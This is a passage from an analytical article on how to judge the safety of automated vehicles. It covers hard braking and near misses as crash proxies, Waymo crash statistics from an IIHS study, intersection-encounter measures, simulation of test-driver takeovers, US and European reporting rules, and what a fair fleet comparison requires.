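expected crashes = distance driven on the stretch × exp(a + b × log(hard-braking rate) + other terms),

where the other terms cover road type, lanes, ramps and bends. The coefficient b was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California, and both were statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California.

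Li and colleagues' description of hard braking as a reliable proxy for crash risk is fair for Virginia but overstated for California. Their example is a motorway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area where hard braking is more than 70 times the state's motorway average. The California coefficient implies that this difference would raise the crash rate by about 9%, while a ramp multiplies it by 3.5. The coefficient may understate how well a raw count of hard braking identifies dangerous places, though, because ramps cause both hard braking and crashes, and the model attributes that shared effect to the ramp.

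The study mainly concerns human drivers and does not separate out automated vehicles. Nearly all the crashes happened before the braking, so the result shows that the same places stay dangerous, not that braking predicts later crashes. A developer instead needs to know whether one version of the software is safer than another on the same roads. The elevenfold difference between the two coefficients is also a reason for caution about conversion factors, since this one did not carry over between human drivers in two American states.

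### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The best public count of driverless crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described trivial contacts, so the researchers kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, plus the doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Both rates exclude motorways.

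These totals are the sums of the mileages and crash counts for the four cities. Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of the human miles, and its human drivers crash most often, which could have skewed the comparison. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives 192 expected crashes and a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean that Waymo crashed as often as human drivers. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crash count.

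| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | 0.24 | 0.16–0.34 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | 0.65 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | 0.29 | 0.11–0.63 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.13–3.7 |

The San Francisco comparison is the least exact because Waymo drove mostly in the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other places around the bay.

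The differences by crash type are larger. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance. Side-on and angled crashes were 61% less common. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more common, but there were only three, so the true rate could be anywhere from well below the human rate to more than three times as high.

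This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. It would be a poor basis for validating near misses, even if Waymo published every near miss it had recorded. With four cities, a correlation between near misses and crashes would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Dividing the crashes by nine types and four cities gives 36 groups, with fewer than two crashes in each on average.

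Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in two crashes between two vehicles. If its logs also held 230 near misses of the same kind, there would be 115 near misses per crash, the same as the SHRP2 multiplier for severe rear-end crashes. But a count of two crashes is compatible with a long-run average from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true ratio could be between 32 and 950.

Most of the 64 crashes also provide little evidence about Waymo's software. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only ten. Those ten occurred over three and a half years, during which the software changed.

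More driving helps, but slowly. At the same rates, the nearly 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had reported by February 2026 would include about 256 such crashes, and the Waymo car would be a likely or possible main contributor in 40 of them. If those 40 were split into an earlier and a later half, they would be just enough to detect a doubling in the number of near misses per crash, but not a 30% change.

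### Contacts too slight for the police

The federal reports contain one layer of a pyramid like Hydén's. Of the 736 incidents that Teoh and colleagues kept from all companies, with and without a driver on board, 159 (22%) were serious enough to be reportable to the police. That share varied greatly by type of crash.

| Type | All contacts | Reportable to police | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing | 94 | 7 | 7% |
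| Sideswipe, same direction | 134 | 15 | 11% |
| Front to rear | 262 | 53 | 20% |
| Angled | 52 | 19 | 37% |
| Side-on | 36 | 26 | 72% |

A company that prevented every backing contact would remove 13% of all contacts but only 4% of the reportable ones. Preventing every side-on contact would remove 5% of all contacts and 16% of the reportable ones. Bärgman's multipliers for human near-crashes vary similarly by type, which suggests that a total count is misleading for automated fleets too. Some of the pattern may come from how the contacts were coded, since the researchers judged seriousness partly by the kind of impact.

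In June 2025 NHTSA raised its reporting thresholds closer to those for police reports. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because it spares analysts from reading hundreds of trivial cases, but it also removes the mildest events from later public data.

### How closely automated cars pass others

Recordings from automated vehicles can be used to compare near-miss measures, but not crashes. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,609 encounters from Waymo and Lyft recordings at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. These are the average values when the two vehicles' paths crossed.

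| Who went first, then second | PET, Waymo data | PET, Lyft data | Minimum TTC, Waymo data | Minimum TTC, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.1 s | 4.7 s | 5.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Human, then automated | 5.3 s | 7.4 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Automated, then human | 3.8 s | 3.9 s | 4.5 s | 3.9 s |

When the automated cars went second, they were clearly more cautious than human drivers as measured by PET, but the difference in minimum TTC was small enough to be chance. A developer could therefore report a large safety gain or almost none from the same encounters, depending on the measure. Human drivers who went second left smaller margins behind an automated car than behind another human, although the PET difference in the Waymo data could also be chance. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people may brake late because they are unsure whether the automated car will yield.

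The insurance study is consistent with this, since Waymo's advantage was much greater for crashes in which its vehicle hit the one ahead than for those in which it was hit from behind. This evidence is only suggestive, because a rear-end crash is a different event from two cars crossing at a stop sign. The encounters were also mild, with a PET of up to 10 seconds, and the averages don't describe the rare closest ones. The researchers did not measure how many near misses each kind of vehicle has per mile.

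### Simulating what a takeover prevented

Takeovers by test drivers are another source of evidence. Engineers can rerun the scene in simulation without the takeover to see whether the car would have hit something. Waymo did this for its early supervised driving around Phoenix.

The method can reveal failures that don't produce a near miss. Suppose the software has not detected a parked lorry, and the test driver brakes firmly 5 seconds before the vehicle would hit it. TTC never falls below 5 seconds, so the event doesn't meet any of the usual thresholds for a near miss, but the rerun ends in a collision.

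However, the result of the rerun depends on the simulator. Once the test driver brakes, the sensors record the scene from positions the car would not have reached under the software's control, so engineers have to generate the data the sensors would have recorded. They also have to assume how other people would have reacted. Nobody can check the result against the real outcome, because the takeover prevented it.

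In *RAVE Checklist*, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) consider it inappropriate to draw conclusions about driverless operation from the crash record of supervised cars, because those cars have a person on board who can step in.

### What operators must report

The main US federal rule covers only crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report a crash if the automated system was engaged during it or within 30 seconds of it. Truck Driver News' *Automated Vehicles Face New Crash Reporting Review* lists the events that a company must report within five days: a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian and, for fully automated systems, a vehicle being towed away. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect these reports for three more years. Companies do not have to report near misses, hard braking or the distance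 they drive. The insurance study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

California's April 2026 rules go further. They require data on hard braking, system failures, immobilised vehicles, collisions and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Inside Global Tech adds that these requirements vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. These notices should create a record of violations that TTC does not detect, such as passing a stopped school bus.

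These data could eventually support a version of the Google comparison for automated fleets, using hard braking, crashes and mileage from the same companies. Some of the rules take effect in stages, so the record is still short. A count of hard braking would also include phantom braking and leave out cases where the software never detected an obstacle.

California no longer requires companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automated mode is switched off. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. It is unclear whether this includes the kind of case that matters most here, such as a test driver braking because working software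 has failed to recognise a cyclist.

In Europe, the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles and UN Regulation No. 157 both require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in use and report critical incidents to the authorities that approve the vehicles. Reportable events under the EU regulation can include an emergency manoeuvre that prevented a collision, but the reports do not give outside researchers a public count. European rules also require event data recorders, but Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues point out in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) that these do not capture detailed information about where an event happened, how the vehicles moved or what surrounded them.

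*SAVeD* (2025) presents a collection of social media videos of crashes and near misses involving cars with driver assistance, partly because official reports leave out near misses. Such videos can show how a near miss happened, but people post the ones they find striking, so nobody can calculate a near-miss rate from them.

### What a fair comparison needs

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing an automated fleet's crash record with a benchmark. Contributors from universities, insurers and developers, including Waymo and Cruise, wrote it for crashes, but most of it applies equally to near misses.

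- Both sides of a comparison need the same reporting threshold. In an earlier study of Waymo, 48% of the reported crashes changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and few human drivers would report those.
- The units must match. Counting each vehicle in a crash gives a US rate 1.8 times as high as counting each crash once.
- Researchers should state their uncertainty and, where they cannot remove a bias, choose the assumption that makes the automated system look less safe.
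- They should describe their methods closely enough for someone with the same data to repeat the work.
- They should be cautious about drawing conclusions from mild events about severe ones, because the contributing factors can differ.

Scanlon and colleagues note that a given percentage reduction in mild crashes does not imply the same reduction in severe ones. They still consider suitable surrogate measures useful while severe crashes are too few to analyse. That seems a reasonable compromise, but showing that a surrogate is suitable for an automated fleet requires near-miss data that outsiders don't have.

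In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with crash and near-crash data, each at a different organisation, about why companies don't share it. The interviewees thought companies could solve the privacy problems, for instance by blurring faces. Their main worry was that sharing the recordings would reveal how a company builds its software, where that software fails and who might be liable. Twelve people are too few to represent the industry, but their answers are consistent with the lack of public data.

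The interviewees also said that safety-critical events have no standard definition, and that each company's choice of definition is part of its strategy. Published totals alone would therefore not let outsiders compare companies that use different thresholds, or two releases from a company that changed its definition in between.

A company could allow a useful test without sharing its recordings by publishing its mileage, crashes and near misses by type for each month, city and software release, under a definition fixed in advance. Outsiders could then check whether releases with fewer near misses went on to have fewer crashes. Even those counts would give competitors some idea of where the software performs poorly. An auditor could instead run the comparison on the company's computers and publish only the result, but other researchers could not then repeat it.
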